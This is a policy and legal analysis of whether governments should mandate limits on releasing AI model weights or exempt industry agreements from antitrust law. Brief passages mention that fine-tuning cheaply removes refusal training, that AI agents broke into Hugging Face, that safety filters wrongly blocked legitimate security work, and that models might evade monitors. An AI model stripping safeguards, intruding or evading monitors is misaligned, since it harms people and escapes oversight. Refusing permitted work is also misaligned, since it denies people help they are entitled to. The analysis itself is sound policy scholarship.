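# Limiting the release of AI model weights: government mandate or antitrust-exempt industry agreement

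## What is being compared, and why does the choice arise?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them for anyone to download, and after that nobody can recall the copies. A government that wants developers to withhold the weights of dangerous models has two broad options. It can order them to, or it can exempt them from the antitrust rules that stop competitors from agreeing to do so. In the United States, members of Congress introduced an exemption bill, the Schiff-Banks bill, in July 2026, and lawmakers and officials have tried or proposed several mandates.

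### Weights and access

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Weights are very expensive to produce through training but cost almost nothing to copy. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. "Open source" traditionally also covers the code and the training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

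A closed model runs on the developer's computers and customers use it through a website or an app, so the developer can watch what they do and intervene. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, screens queries for signs of hacking or biological-weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic had banned accounts for misusing Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

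Releasing the weights ends that oversight. Anyone can copy and redistribute the file indefinitely, and Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can remove that safeguard with little cost or effort by training the model further on new examples (fine-tuning). Users can even weaken the safety training by accident. Licence terms offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes anyway.

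A regulator cannot recall published model weights as it can a defective car. A fine for publishing dangerous weights might deter the next developer, but it would not retrieve the weights. Any restraint, public or private, therefore has to take effect before publication, based on tests that estimate what the model could do if misused. Both a government mandate and an industry agreement need a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability above which developers are to withhold the weights.

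Experts disagree about how close current models are to such a level. In mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, though they warned against treating that as evidence of safety. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic was arguing by September 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major cyberattack risk. Anthropic's claim needs checking because the company sells closed access and competes with models like GLM-5.3, but that competition isn't a reason to dismiss the claim.

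### What release is good for

Lower prices are the most tangible benefit. Any company with servers can host an open-weight model, and competition among hosts pushes the price toward the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains. Users also don't have to depend on a supplier. A firm with its own copy can retrain the model, keep its data in-house and continue using the model if the developer raises its prices or loses interest. Mozilla, an advocate of openness, cites East African farmers who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone with no signal.

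Releasing the weights also lets outside researchers study the inside of a model, whereas customers of a closed service can only send it prompts and read its responses. According to CBS News, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter that open models increase transparency and help people find and fix vulnerabilities. *Media Monitor* cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

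Much of this would remain possible under a sensible threshold, since a model small enough for a phone is unlikely to come near one. Cyber defence is a harder case, because a threshold on hacking ability could take away the downloadable models that defenders most want. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models. Their safety filters misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so it used open-weight models instead.

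### Why withholding alone may not work

Suppose two developers each have a model whose weights both consider too dangerous to release. If only one releases its weights, the public is exposed to the danger anyway, and users who want a downloadable model go to that developer. If both withhold, the danger stays contained and neither loses those users to the other. Each may prefer that outcome and still release its weights, because neither can be sure the other will withhold.

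The Manhattan Institute finds that programmers who want a downloadable model increasingly start with Qwen or DeepSeek, both Chinese, and attributes this to irregular American releases. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

Most recent legal writing is about a different kind of restraint, agreements to slow or pause AI development. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, recalls that a 2023 open letter asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months and drew tens of thousands of signatures. No developer paused. The incentive problem is similar for weights, but a single release of a comparable model can undo everyone else's restraint, whereas a partial slowdown may still gain some time. However, rivals would notice a breach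 of a weights agreement at once because publication is public, while secret training is much harder to detect.

Joint restraint would also burden some developers more than others. According to the Manhattan Institute, the leading American developers do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear that others would use the weights to train imitations. A promise to withhold weights would be a small burden for them and a much larger one for a developer that wins its users by publishing.

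### Why competitors cannot safely agree today

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic American antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The U.S. Supreme Court has acknowledged that, read literally, this would outlaw ordinary commercial contracts, so courts have developed two main tests. Under the per se rule, some agreements between competitors are illegal whatever their justification. Price fixing is the standard example, and courts ordinarily treat agreements to limit output the same way. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, under which courts weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

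*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) defines an output restriction as an agreement to limit the production, development or availability of a product. A pact to withhold weights fits that definition well, since it takes the downloadable version off the market. The developers could reply that customers may still buy access, but a plaintiff would point out that downloadable copies allow independent hosts to undercut closed services. Courts have occasionally declined to apply the per se rule to arrangements with which they had little experience, so the developers could argue for the same treatment, though with little certainty of success.

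A developer that withholds on its own breaks no rule here, because Section 1 requires an agreement. Felstead works through four versions of a scheme in which developers pause when a model fails a safety test:

- Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure. This carries little antitrust risk.
- Developers sign a contract with one another. This risks per se condemnation.
- Each developer signs separately with a shared auditor. This is easier to defend, but one firm's failed test still suppresses another firm's output.
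- The law requires the pause. Compliance violates nothing.

Felstead's analysis is about pauses, but it should also apply to limits on releasing weights, since it depends on who has agreed with whom. It also reveals a problem with such agreements, because the commitments, notices to rivals, verification and penalties that help an agreement hold are also what Felstead lists as proof in court that one exists.

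The Justice Department can sue or prosecute developers under antitrust law, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil cases. State attorneys general can sue for their residents or enforce state antitrust law. Private plaintiffs can also sue, often as a class, and recover three times their losses (treble damages) if they win. Developers could therefore still face lawsuits even if the federal administration supported their agreement. In recent merger cases, some states have publicly disagreed with the federal enforcers or brought their own actions, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Division Defers to State Attorneys General*.

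An alleged agreement to slow AI development has already drawn a private lawsuit. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action alleging an illegal pact, according to Huamani's Associated Press report, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) adds that they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. An agreement on weights would probably attract different plaintiffs, such as hosting companies that would have no new models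 to host.

Existing antitrust protections do not cover an industry agreement to limit the release of model weights. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but the Act excludes agreements that restrict output (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). The federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

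### Can developers plead safety?

The obvious defence is that the agreement protects the public. The leading case against that defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society barred its 69,000 members from competitive bidding, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would tempt engineers into cheap, shoddy designs and endanger the public.

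The trial court made no findings on whether bidding led to dangerous work, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that none were needed. Under the rule of reason, courts consider whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is good. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people, and the Court thought that an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal" of the statute. The argument that an industry is too special for competition belongs before Congress, which can grant an exemption.

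That reasoning counts against an agreement to withhold weights, which is justified entirely by the claim that competitive release is too dangerous. Felstead gives the best reply, arguing that frontier AI may be different in kind. The potential harm is catastrophic and diffuse, and it falls largely on people who aren't party to any transaction. The Court assumed that free choice among sellers improves safety as well as price and quality, but a buyer has no similar incentive to protect strangers from a pathogen or a cyberattack.

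This argument is serious, but part of it applied equally in 1978, when the Court made no exception for people who cross a bridge without having hired its engineer. Developers would have to rely on the scale of the harm and the impossibility of recalling released weights. They would have some support from a footnote in which the Court noted that courts have upheld safety-related marketing restraints that had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably ancillary to protecting the public. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues more broadly in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that agreements that prevent catastrophe increase output and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them.

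Another possible legal route is through a professional body. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* argues that such a body's ethical ban on building unsafe AI could plausibly qualify for the rule of reason, provided that the ban corrects a market failure and does not directly affect price or output. The paper does not claim that the ban would survive that test. A pact among companies to keep a product off the market has an even weaker case for rule-of-reason treatment. A court might accept one of these arguments, but a company's lawyers have to advise before any court has ruled, and the company risks years of litigation and treble damages.

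### A duty and a permission

A mandate is a binding government rule or order that forbids, delays or sets conditions on the release of model weights. An antitrust exemption is a statute under which specified joint conduct does not violate antitrust law. An exempt agreement is an industry agreement, protected by such a statute, to withhold weights.

A government mandate and an antitrust exemption address different problems. A mandate imposes a duty, so it can restrain a developer that wants to publish its model weights. An exemption only removes a legal obstacle for developers that already want to withhold weights together but fear an antitrust lawsuit. It leaves all other developers as free to publish as before. Participants may bind themselves by contract, but the exemption does not require anyone to sign. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former antitrust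 officials doubt the obstacle is large enough to need a statute.

A mandate also avoids the antitrust problem. Felstead observes that complying with a binding legal mandate is plainly not a conspiracy among competitors. He was writing about a statutory duty to stop development, but the point also applies to a duty to withhold weights, because each developer obeys the government and needs no agreement with a rival. The protection presumably covers only what the law requires. If the law set a threshold and the developers privately agreed on a stricter one, their agreement would be subject to Section 1 like any other.

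The choice between a government mandate and an industry agreement depends on how soon each could take effect (speed), whether the people who set the threshold for restricting release understand the models (expertise), and who must answer for the decision (accountability). It also depends on how easily the restricted firms could shape each option to their own advantage (capture), which developers it would reach (coverage), and whether it would outlast a change of government or of commercial incentives (durability).

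## How would a government mandate on weight release work?

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose language model and plans to publish the weights in three weeks. Training took slightly more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The company's own tests suggest the model could help a novice make a biological weapon by troubleshooting laboratory work that normally requires an expert. Filters on the company's servers catch most such requests, but anyone who downloaded the weights could run the model without those filters. The company still thinks release would do more good than harm, and no federal statute in force requires it to ask permission.

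To stop the release, officials need a rule that covers the model, evidence from tests and someone with the authority to decide. Their order then has to prohibit the right conduct, carry a penalty large enough to deter the company and survive an appeal. If any of these steps fails, the weights could end up on the internet. American officials and lawmakers have used or proposed three legal instruments that might work: export controls, an order to a single company and a dedicated statute.

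### Export controls and the exemption for published weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most American export controls. In January 2025 it extended them to model weights for the first time through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion rule. BIS warned of dangers like the one in the example, such as a model trained on chemical or biological data giving non-experts the protocols and troubleshooting they need to produce weapons at low cost.

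Under the rule, a developer would generally have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that officials would have approved applications by default for a list of lower-risk countries and denied them by default for the rest.

Publishing the weights required no licence, so the company in the example could have posted its model for anyone to download. A rival that kept a similar model private would have needed a licence to send it to a single firm in Brazil, and officials would probably have refused.

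BIS had two reasons for this exemption. American export regulations do not cover "published" software and technology, meaning anything available to the public without limits on further distribution, and BIS applied the same principle to weights. BIS also judged that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks", according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay that quotes the rule. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications policy agency, had taken a similar position in 2024, when it recommended that the government monitor open models and keep the option of restricting future classes of weights.

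*The Open Weight Paradox* calls the rule largely symbolic because of its exemptions. That is fair about weight release, but BIS was mainly trying to stop countries of concern from stealing closed models or getting them through intermediaries.

The exemption also loosened the controls on closed models. BIS did not control a closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one, presumably because guarding a weaker model achieves little when anyone can download a stronger one. If the leading published model had used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would have needed no licence. But BIS compared the models only by training operations, so the closed model might have been much better at biology.

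BIS believed that no existing model met the definition, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). The Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal before companies had to comply. A future administration could try again with a narrower definition of "published" that excludes dangerous weights. The government did something similar with encryption software in the 1990s, and a graduate student sued.

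### An order to one company

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to send Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs a licence for particular items. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and that it covered any export or transfer of the Mythos and Fable models, including to foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to such models and to providing access to them.

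Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers, although the directive applied only to foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Presumably the company could not sort its customers by nationality quickly enough. By the end of June the department had authorised Anthropic to supply the models to specific trusted partners.

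The directive restricted access to models that ran on Anthropic's servers. It did not concern weight release, since Anthropic had not published the weights or proposed to. The episode shows how quickly officials can act against a named company, but it is only indirect evidence about whether they could stop a company from publishing weights.

A letter of this kind would solve the first problem in the example, because officials could name the model instead of setting a general threshold. The later steps look weaker. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had not disclosed the order, so outsiders could not check the evidence or the legal reasoning. The company could also argue that export rules stop applying to weights once it has published them. Officials would answer that the weights were still private, and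 therefore controlled, when the letter arrived, and it isn't clear who would win.

Officials also have to know about the model before its release. Under an executive order of June 2026, the Trump administration drew up a framework for voluntary government reviews of frontier models before release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported in early August that the framework exempted open-weight models, though officials had told the industry they were considering expanding it. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* also reported the exemption and added that the White House did not plan to publish the framework.

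### What a statute could add

Congress could create a power specifically to limit weight release. The closest current proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte, the Democrat Lori Trahan and others. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction and referral to two committees on 23 July 2026. Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

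The bill has no exemption for open-weight models. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying", which clearly covers releasing weights. The bill also lists releasing weights among the changes to a model that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

The model in the example would fall just inside the bill, which covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A specialised model trained only on genetic sequences probably would not, because the bill requires a frontier model to have been trained on a broad data set. BIS had used a model of roughly that kind to illustrate the danger. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the computing threshold, but only Congress could lower it. If developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing, dangerous models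 could fall below the threshold.

The Secretary would also have to show a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Help with a biological weapon counts if that help is not publicly available. The company would surely argue that its model only repeats what is in textbooks. It would have more trouble relying on a rival's chatbot that gives the same answers, because the bill excludes public information only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model.

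### Who tests, and who decides?

The amount of outside testing would depend on the size of the company. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

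If the company had spent only $2 billion, it would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and hire an auditor each year to check that it had. The framework would have to explain how the company uses outside assessors, but the company would choose them, and no licensed verifier would monitor it for the government. If the framework ruled out publishing a model like this one, the Attorney General could seek an injunction and a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A company with a more permissive framework would face less legal risk, although the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements.

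The most serious gap is timing. A developer would have to publish a report with its risk assessments before deploying a new model or at the same time. A simultaneous report is tolerable for a model on the developer's servers, because the Secretary could read it and order the service offline the next day. For published weights, that would be too late, because people could already have downloaded them. Unless the company, a verifier or a whistleblower had warned the government earlier, the Secretary might learn of the danger only when the public did.

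Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that a Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), would prohibit deployment of a covered model, expressly including open-source release, unless the developer was complying with a federal testing programme. Developers would have to hand over their weights and training data on request, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* puts the penalty at no less than $1 million a day. However, because the prohibition depends on taking part in the programme, a company could submit an alarming model, cooperate fully and still publish it unless officials had a separate power to stop it.

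Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would decide and would have to consult the Under Secretary, but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The Secretary would have to set out the factual basis in writing and apply any testing methods the department had published. A provisional order could come first, based on a preliminary determination and without a technical assessment.

The bill defines an imminent risk as "present or impending" and gives no time limit. The company could argue that the risk is not imminent because a novice would need many months to turn the model's advice into a weapon. The Secretary's best reply is that the risk should be judged at the time of release, because no order issued after publication could prevent the harm. That reading makes more sense for weights, but a court would have to accept it.

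### The order and the appeal

The Secretary could limit an order to particular channels of access. For example, the order could forbid offering the weights for download but let the company keep selling access through its own servers, which would preserve much of the model's value. Unless the Secretary specified otherwise, the order would also cover fine-tuned or merged versions and later models trained substantially on the original's outputs.

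The Secretary would have to state what would end the order and describe any corrective action that could remove the danger. For a hosted model, that action might be a better filter. For weights, there is no obvious easy fix. The company might have to retrain the model without the dangerous biology and then show that outsiders could not cheaply put the knowledge back.

Each order would be temporary. If the company contested it, the longest timetable would run as follows:

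- Day 0: the Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately.
- Day 10: the company's last chance to apply for an expedited hearing.
- Day 40: the Secretary's deadline for holding the hearing and ruling.
- Day 45: the provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it.
- After that: a final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

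These limits would protect the company from an indefinite ban on thin evidence. But if an order against weight release lapsed, even by mistake, the company could publish the weights immediately. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, and could issue a final order only while a provisional one was still in effect. Officials would therefore have to meet every deadline for as long as the model remained dangerous.

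Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day and, if the violation was wilful, ten years in prison. An order would bind the company, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them, which could include a website that hosted the download. It would be much harder to use against someone who had already copied the file and reposted it independently.

The company would first appeal within the Commerce Department, where the Secretary would have to disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. A court could not ordinarily review the order until it became final. Then the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Filing the suit would not suspend the order.

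A slow court case hurts both sides. A company that wins after four months may have a model nobody wants by then. But if the judge suspends the order while the case continues, the company can publish the model, and the government gains nothing by winning on appeal.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes Section 8 as the only way any federal actor, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill became law, the Commerce Department could no longer use an export letter to stop a model's release on those grounds.

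### Are model weights speech?

The company could also argue that publishing the weights is speech protected by the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that stop publication in advance. Whether the First Amendment applies to model weights is an open question.

The most relevant litigation began with Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley who wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Export controls required him to get the State Department's permission before sharing it. The department refused permission for the source code, the version programmers write and read, and for the academic paper describing the algorithm. Bernstein sued, and the district court held that both were speech. It even suggested that object code, the ones and zeros a machine runs, was speech too.

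A panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court also ruled for Bernstein, on narrower grounds. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and it did not rule on object code. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts that the State Department settled before the full court could rule and let Bernstein post his work. The panel's opinion therefore has no legal force, though other courts have often cited it.

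Two later decisions do have force. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court agreed that the First Amendment covers source code for defeating the copy protection on DVDs, but it upheld an order against distributing the program because the order was aimed at what the program did. A court could therefore accept that weights are speech and still uphold a mandate against releasing them.

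Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the developer should lose at the first stage. People use source code to explain ideas to one another, but weights are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot read, and their main use is to make a computer do something. He borrows an example from Orin Kerr, another law professor, that a new padlock is not speech even though handing it to someone may be the best way to explain it. Rozenshtein allows for exceptions, such as a developer who publishes weights to protest regulation, but he thinks the government could still win those cases if its interest was important and the restriction was no broader than necessary.

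Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* applies similar reasoning to a bill that would restrict release only if the developer could not certify that its model was reasonably safe. Such a law regulates weights because of the dangerous abilities they provide, regardless of what, if anything, they express.

Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, disagrees. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024) argues that the government must show that such regulations are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Paradis considers a language model's weights to be data that encode an enormous collection of human speech. Developers choose what goes into that collection, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024),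 the U.S. Supreme Court treated the curation of other people's speech as expression. Paradis doesn't think it matters that nobody can read the weights, because a digital photograph is also unreadable until software decodes it.

The photograph comparison answers the claim that speech must be readable well, but it is less convincing against the padlock comparison, because a government that restricts a model for helping to make weapons is not concerned with the model's opinions. The biological example is awkward for Rozenshtein's side too, because a model that coaches a novice through a laboratory procedure does so by producing words, whereas the danger from a model that hacks into a computer by itself is clearly in its actions. Paradis accepts that existing doctrine would support laws against generating instructions for making illegal drugs, but he distinguishes such laws from one that restricts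 the model itself.

For the company in the example, the label might matter less than the details of the order. Preventing a biological attack is about as compelling as government interests get, and Paradis notes that strict scrutiny has not always been fatal to laws on national security. The dispute would be over the evidence and the order's breadth. An order against downloads of one tested model, with hosted access still available, would have a reasonable chance of surviving even strict scrutiny, but a ban on publishing any model above a computing threshold would be much harder to defend. Paradis also limits his argument to language models and assumes that a model of protein folding, for instance, would get only the protection that scientific data gets. The European Union's AI Act, which lets regulators restrict the market access of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, is not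 subject to this American test.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, October 2026) proposes a way to legislate before the courts decide whether weights are speech. Vagle considers that question unclear and argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections regardless. This seems sensible because, although the protections would slow the government somewhat, without them a single adverse ruling could invalidate the whole system.

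Such protections might resemble those in existing law. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the censor, allowed only a brief restraint before the matter went to court, and required a prompt judicial decision. Courts also expect licensing standards to be clear enough to limit officials' discretion.

The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would meet some of these requirements. It defines the risk, sets short deadlines and puts the burden on the Secretary at the hearing. But the company might have to wait up to 45 days before a court could review the order, and the court would then consider only whether the Secretary had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully. The bill lets courts hear claims that Section 8 itself is unconstitutional, but it is less clear whether a company could use that exception during those 45 days to argue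 that a particular order violated its freedom of speech.

### Why a private agreement mostly avoids this challenge

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so a developer can withhold its weights without violating it, even under a contract with its rivals. A user who objected could complain under antitrust law but would have no free-speech claim against the developers.

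Government pressure could change that. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that a New York regulator had pressured insurers to cut ties with it. The Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A Commerce official could therefore praise an agreement to withhold weights but, if weights count as speech, could not threaten to hold up a developer's export licences until it signed. Since June 2026 developers have had good reason to take even a mild hint from the department seriously, so persuasion may be hard to distinguish from a threat.

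Officials might also turn private conduct into government action without threatening anyone. *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned federal rules that allowed, but did not require, railways to test some employees for drugs. The Supreme Court still applied the constitutional limits on government searches, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing, made clear that it strongly preferred testing, and wanted to share in the results.

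An antitrust exemption also removes a legal obstacle. That alone probably would not turn a private agreement into government action, and *Skinner* was not about speech. A court would be more likely to find government action if officials also wrote the capability threshold, urged developers to sign and collected the test results. A developer that had joined reluctantly could then argue that the government was behind the restriction, and the courts would face the same dispute over whether weights are speech.

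## How would an antitrust exemption for a joint agreement work?

The proposed *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would let AI developers make certain agreements to delay or withhold their models without violating antitrust law, provided that they notify the Justice Department first and can prove a safety purpose if someone sues. It would not create a regulator or a licence. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and Representatives Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced it in the House.

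Weight release was not the main reason for the bill. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which argues for the bill, is mostly about distillation, in which a rival collects a closed model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. If several American developers have similar new models, a Chinese company needs access to only one of them to do this, so the developers would have to restrict access together. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation.

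Meserole's testimony is decent evidence that company lawyers are nervous, although he speaks for companies that would benefit from the bill. The article has a similar limitation, since its writers belong to an institute that advised the bill's sponsors. Neither source is strong evidence about weights, because the leading closed developers already withhold theirs without an agreement. But the bill covers every kind of release, so it would apply to weights too.

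### The six risks

An agreement qualifies only if it aims to reduce a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". The bill lists six:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity one of them controls, steals, distils, develops or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
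- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or on public health or safety.
- AI substantially reduces the ability of its developer, or of a responsible authority, to oversee it, restrict access to it or shut it down.
- AI improves AI autonomously, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above.
- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access, such as theft of its weights, that creates a substantial risk of those harms or benefits one of the four countries.

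The weapons risk is the natural basis for an agreement on weights. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill sets no minimum for casualties, damage or training operations, so developers would choose their own capability threshold. They could cover a small specialised biology model that the FRONTIER Act would probably miss, but they could also set the threshold much lower than the danger justifies.

Read literally, the fourth risk, loss of control, might cover every weight release, because a developer that publishes its weights can no longer restrict access to the model or shut it down. Developers could then agree to publish no weights at all, even those of harmless models. A court would more likely require the model itself to cause the loss of control, for instance by evading its monitors. The clause's examples are "unauthorized, deceptive, evasive, or malicious activity", and those words do not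 fit well with a developer deliberately publishing its weights.

### What the developers must do

Section 3(a)(1) of the bill lets companies exchange information and assistance about a covered risk. Section 3(a)(2) lets them make agreements to reduce a covered risk by "delaying or otherwise limiting the release" of AI, or its deployment, use, development, training or testing. Because the bill lists release and deployment separately, developers could agree to keep weights private and still sell access. The bill doesn't limit how long an agreement can last, so a permanent one could qualify.

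The agreement is protected only if, before the restriction starts, the developers send written notice to the Assistant Attorney General who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The notice must describe the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but it need not include test results. Nobody has to approve it and there is no waiting period, so the developers could cancel a release the same day they file.

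The agreement's "exclusive purpose" must also be to reduce covered risks, though the bill allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to serve other purposes. A company that receives information or assistance from another must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls on other uses. In practice, a developer would have to keep a rival's test results away from its sales staff.

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so it does not prevent a lawsuit. The plaintiff has to prove the antitrust violation as usual, and each developer then has to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. Judges can rarely decide a dispute about purpose from the complaint alone, so even developers that eventually win may first have to hand over documents and send executives to testify.

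### Secrecy and injunctions

The Justice Department would have to keep the notice secret, even from Freedom of Information Act requests, and could use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction and to pursue one. Apparently it could not give the notice to the Commerce Department as grounds for a mandate, even if four developers had reported that their models could help someone make a biological weapon.

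Secrecy has a reasonable purpose, since attackers might learn from a public notice which models are dangerous and why. But the government would not tell customers or excluded rivals that an agreement existed. The bill does not stop the developers from announcing it themselves. If they relied on the exemption in court, they would also have to show they had given notice, though a judge could limit who saw the details.

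If an agreement would otherwise violate antitrust law, the Attorney General could still get an injunction against it when the developers fail to prove that they acted in good faith and that safety was their only purpose. If they do prove this, the Attorney General would have to show that the agreement is reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall, and showing that it raises prices would not be enough.

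An agreement to withhold weights could conceivably increase risk. Defenders might lose access to a model they need. Hugging Face, for example, might have lacked one when it investigated the July break-in if no capable open-weight model had existed. Users might also switch to a foreign model with weaker safeguards. An injunction against the agreement for increasing risk would end it without exposing the developers to damages, and each developer could still withhold its weights on its own.

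### State antitrust law

The Schiff and Banks bill takes its definition of antitrust law from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That definition covers the main federal statutes, and state antitrust laws to the extent that they are consistent with the federal ones. The bill adds that state laws are consistent "to the extent they do not conflict". Most state statutes closely follow Section 1 of the Sherman Act, so the exemption should also defeat an ordinary claim under state law.

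It is less clear whether the exemption covers a state law that prohibits more than federal law does. A state attorney general could argue that such a law conflicts with the federal statutes, so it falls outside the definition and still applies. The developers would reply that a state cannot punish what Congress has expressly allowed. They might well win, but they would have to litigate the point because the bill has no separate clause overriding state law.

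### What the bill leaves out

No developer would have to join an agreement, and the bill sets no penalty for leaving one. A signatory could withdraw and publish its weights the same day. The developers could write their own penalties into the contract, and those would probably qualify for the exemption if they served only to keep the weights private. The bill has no expiration date, so the exemption would last until Congress repealed it.

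Under Section 3(d), the protection for sharing information does not permit price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolising, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. Oddly, the section does not apply that list to agreements that limit release. The drafters may have feared that the list would cancel the exemption for those agreements, since rivals that jointly refuse to supply a product are already doing something close to a boycott.

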